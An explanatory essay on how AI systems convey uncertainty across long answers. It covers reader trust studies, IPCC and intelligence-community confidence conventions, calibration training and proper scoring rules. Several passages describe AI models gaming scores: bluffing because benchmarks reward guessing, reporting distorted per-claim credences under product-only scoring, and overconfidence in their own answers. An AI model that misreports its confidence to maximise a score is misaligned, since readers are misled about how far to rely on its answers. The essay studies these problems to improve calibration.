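Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained this as anchoring, in which people start from the 90% or the 10% and adjust too little. "Every claim is true" has the same form as the seven red draws, and "at least one claim is false" has the same form as the last bet, so readers are likely to overestimate the probability of the first and underestimate that of the second. Unlike the marble draws, errors in an answer often cluster, which happens to make the high estimate less wrong.

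The wording and length of an answer also affect how much people trust it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) gave people models' answers to questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the standard explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording of the explanations reflected the model's own confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

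Each question in the experiment had a single answer, so the results don't directly show how people judge a page of claims. If the effect carries over, each added claim lowers the probability that the whole page is true, while the added length raises the reader's trust in it.

Whether a warning is in the first person may also matter. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an AI search tool. Beginning answers with phrases like "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the tool less often and answer correctly more often, mainly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

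Studies of confidence markings within a text are fairly encouraging. Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft had people use an AI search tool to choose between cars. People relied too much on the tool when it was wrong, but colour-coded highlighting of doubtful information helped them spot the errors and make better choices. Hyo Jin Do and colleagues at IBM tested several designs on 208 people, who preferred and trusted the one that coloured every phrase by its estimated accuracy and rated it as making answers easier to check. These opinions are weaker evidence, because a design can feel helpful without improving judgement.

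Whether marking parts of an answer helps can depend on how those parts are chosen. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers code suggestions from an AI. Highlighting the tokens with the lowest probabilities was no better than highlighting nothing. Highlighting the tokens that a separate model expected programmers to change helped them work faster and make more targeted edits. In code, as in a biography, improbable wording isn't necessarily a likely mistake.

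Marking only the doubtful claims may make the rest look verified. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false news headlines had a warning, people rated false headlines without one as more accurate than they otherwise would have. They called this the implied truth effect. A system that flags three claims out of 20 should therefore tell the reader whether it checked the other 17.

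### How climate scientists and intelligence analysts do it

These problems arose in long expert reports well before they arose in chatbot answers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has given its authors common guidance since the early 2000s. The 2010 version separates confidence from likelihood. Confidence, rated from very low to very high, describes how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

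The guidance also suggests that when one finding depends on another, authors judge the cause and the effect separately, since the effect may be almost certain if the cause occurs even though the cause is doubtful. They might have low confidence that an ice sheet will collapse this century but high confidence that flooding would follow if it did. A single label for "the ice sheet will collapse and cause flooding" would hide the difference. The two judgments correspond to P(A) and P(B | A) in the chain rule, which are 0.96 and 0.99 in the Anna Novak example.

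ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards that US intelligence agencies follow, also distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because a statement like "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" would confuse readers. In finished reports, they must also use the shared-assumption format, stating any assumption that is the linchpin of an argument and explaining what would follow if it were wrong.

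An AI may assign a probability of 0.95 to two claims when one rests on several good sources and the other on a rough estimate that a single new document could change. An answer that gives only the probability leaves out this difference.

The weak point of both systems is their use of words to express probabilities. "Likely" means at least 66% in an IPCC report and 55% to 80% in an American intelligence assessment. David Budescu and colleagues found that people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intends, even when they have the official definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the word reduced this gap.

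An IPCC summary puts confidence labels on individual findings, of which there are dozens, but not on the summary as a whole. This makes sense when different readers need different parts of the document. But it doesn't help someone whose plan depends on ten findings at once. That reader has to work out from the text which of the ten share a model or an assumption.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

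If the aim is to give readers the right degree of confidence, one could measure that directly, as Neil Band and colleagues did in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

Researchers trained a Llama 2 model in two stages. First, it learned from examples to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance that" in its paragraphs. Then it wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a second model, simulating a reader, used the paragraph to forecast the answer to a question that the first model hadn't seen. If the paragraph gave a 70% chance that a composer was born in Warsaw, the simulated reader might forecast Warsaw with a probability of 0.7. The first model received a higher reward when the forecast gave the correct answer a higher probability. Forecasts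 based on its text were better calibrated than forecasts based on text from models trained only to be factual, and about as accurate.

This approach can compare any of the six formats because it scores what readers conclude, not how the text is worded. But the results depend on which questions readers are asked. The experiment's questions were about single facts, so readers could do well on all of them and still believe that a text with 20 claims, each given 0.95 confidence, was 95% likely to be free of errors. Asking readers to forecast how many claims are false, or whether any are, would reveal this mistake.

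Zhang and colleagues trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. They object that phrases expressing confidence within the text are hard for a program to process. A program can easily sort sentences by score or hide those below 6. The two methods suit different readers, and one answer could use both.

### Scores that reward honest numbers

A trained model tends to report whatever numbers earned it the most reward. Suppose it makes two independent claims, with credences of 0.9 and 0.6, and the trainer multiplies its reported credences and scores only the product. The honest product is 0.54, but the model can also reach 0.54 by reporting 0.6 and 0.9, which makes the safe claim look doubtful, or by reporting 1 and 0.54. All three pairs earn the same score, so the score can't train the model to report the right credence for each claim. Training on final outcomes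 has this weakness whenever the outcome doesn't show which step failed.

Scoring each claim separately with a proper score, such as the Brier score, removes the problem. The number for the whole answer also needs its own score, and the model must be free to report something other than the product of the claims' numbers. Suppose two claims are either both true or both false, with equal chances, so the honest report is 0.5 for each claim and 0.5 for the pair. If the model has to report the product for the pair, it minimizes its total expected Brier penalty by reporting about 0.59 for each claim, which gives 0.35 for the pair and makes all three numbers wrong. If it can choose the pair's number freely and each number is scored separately, it does best by reporting 0.5 for all three.

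With separate numbers, readers could also judge whether errors in the claims are related. A reader who sees 0.95 on each of 20 claims and 0.74 on the whole answer can infer that errors tend to occur together.

Proper scores don't constrain what a model writes about. Zhang and colleagues use a logarithmic score, which gives a false sentence a penalty of 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.9 at a confidence of 0.6. There is no penalty for a false sentence with a confidence of 0 or a trivial true one with a confidence of 1. A model could therefore get a perfect confidence score with statements that are useless to the reader. To discourage this, Zhang and colleagues also reward the model for being informative.

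The tests that developers use to compare models mostly reward bluffing over admitting uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

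"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 3 points for a target of 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. Because the instructions state the target, the same model can be the best at every target. Testers can compare the model's accuracy and error rates at different targets without asking it for a probability.

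For a biography, Kalai and colleagues count a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they say it would be natural to consider degrees. With a target of 0.75, an answer with 20 independent claims at 0.95 has an expected score of −1.57, so the model should refuse to write it. Five such claims would score about 0.1, and a single claim would score 0.80, the highest expected score for any number of them. If each claim is graded separately, the 20 claims together score 16. Grading whole answers as right or wrong encourages bluffing when errors carry no penalty, and encourages saying very little when they do. Grading claims separately avoids both problems but gives the model no reason to report how likely the whole answer is to be free of errors, so the whole answer needs a separate score.

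### What developers ask for

In their published guidelines for model behavior, Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for honesty about uncertainty. Anthropic asks Claude not to convey more or less confidence than it has (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026). In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi lists "calibrated" right after "truthful" among the honesty properties.

In August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In October it reorganised the document around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. OpenAI admits that its models don't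 yet fully reflect the document, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

An earlier version, from October 2025, was more specific about omissions. In it, OpenAI (2025) asked its models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, and defined lying by omission as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. By that standard, a model comes close to lying if it can tell that a drug dose it gives is as likely to be wrong as right and deliberately hides this behind a general warning. The standard is harder to apply to 20 claims at 0.95 confidence, because a model could convey the right confidence in each one and still leave the reader badly wrong about the whole answer. Learning that there is only a 36% chance that all 20 are right would materially change that reader's understanding,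 so a forthright model should mention it to anyone who plans to rely on every claim.

### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

All this assumes the model has sound credences to report. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions with one of the four options already filled in as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation in one version and in the user's message in the other.

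Average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answers on all three measures. The difference was 16 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of the word "true", 18 when the model gave a percentage, and 27 when it chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high". The difference varied a lot between models. When asked for a percentage, the larger Qwen3 model was 35 points more confident in its "own" answers, and the larger Llama model only 1.5. GPT-5.2 was also more confident in its "own" answers, by 8 to 22 points.

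The models' confidence in the four rival options should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the model's own turn, and between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's. Moving the answer to the user's turn therefore reduces the overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it.

The researchers filled in each option in turn, so the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer attributed to it as one it had reason to give. The pattern also held for maths problems and for questions without listed options, but they leave open whether it extends to open-ended writing. Readers can still easily try their remedy on a long answer by pasting the text into a new user message and asking for the confidence there.

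Models can be well calibrated or even underconfident. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence two models stated with their answers was close to their accuracy, with calibration errors of 0.029 and 0.048. When one of them, DeepSeek Flash, rated its answers afterwards, it was underconfident, averaging 0.78 when 91% of its answers were right. In the same study, Wikipedia contradicted five biographical claims, one of which had a confidence of at least 0.90. Meyer and colleagues recommend using confidence to decide what to check, and warn that a precise number can make people trust an answer too much.

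Overconfidence in individual claims distorts some whole-answer numbers far more than others. Suppose an answer contains 20 independent claims, each with a stated confidence of 0.95, when the right credence is 0.80. The expected share of true claims is then 0.80 instead of 0.95, and the expected number of errors is four instead of one. The probability that every claim is true is about 1% instead of 36%.
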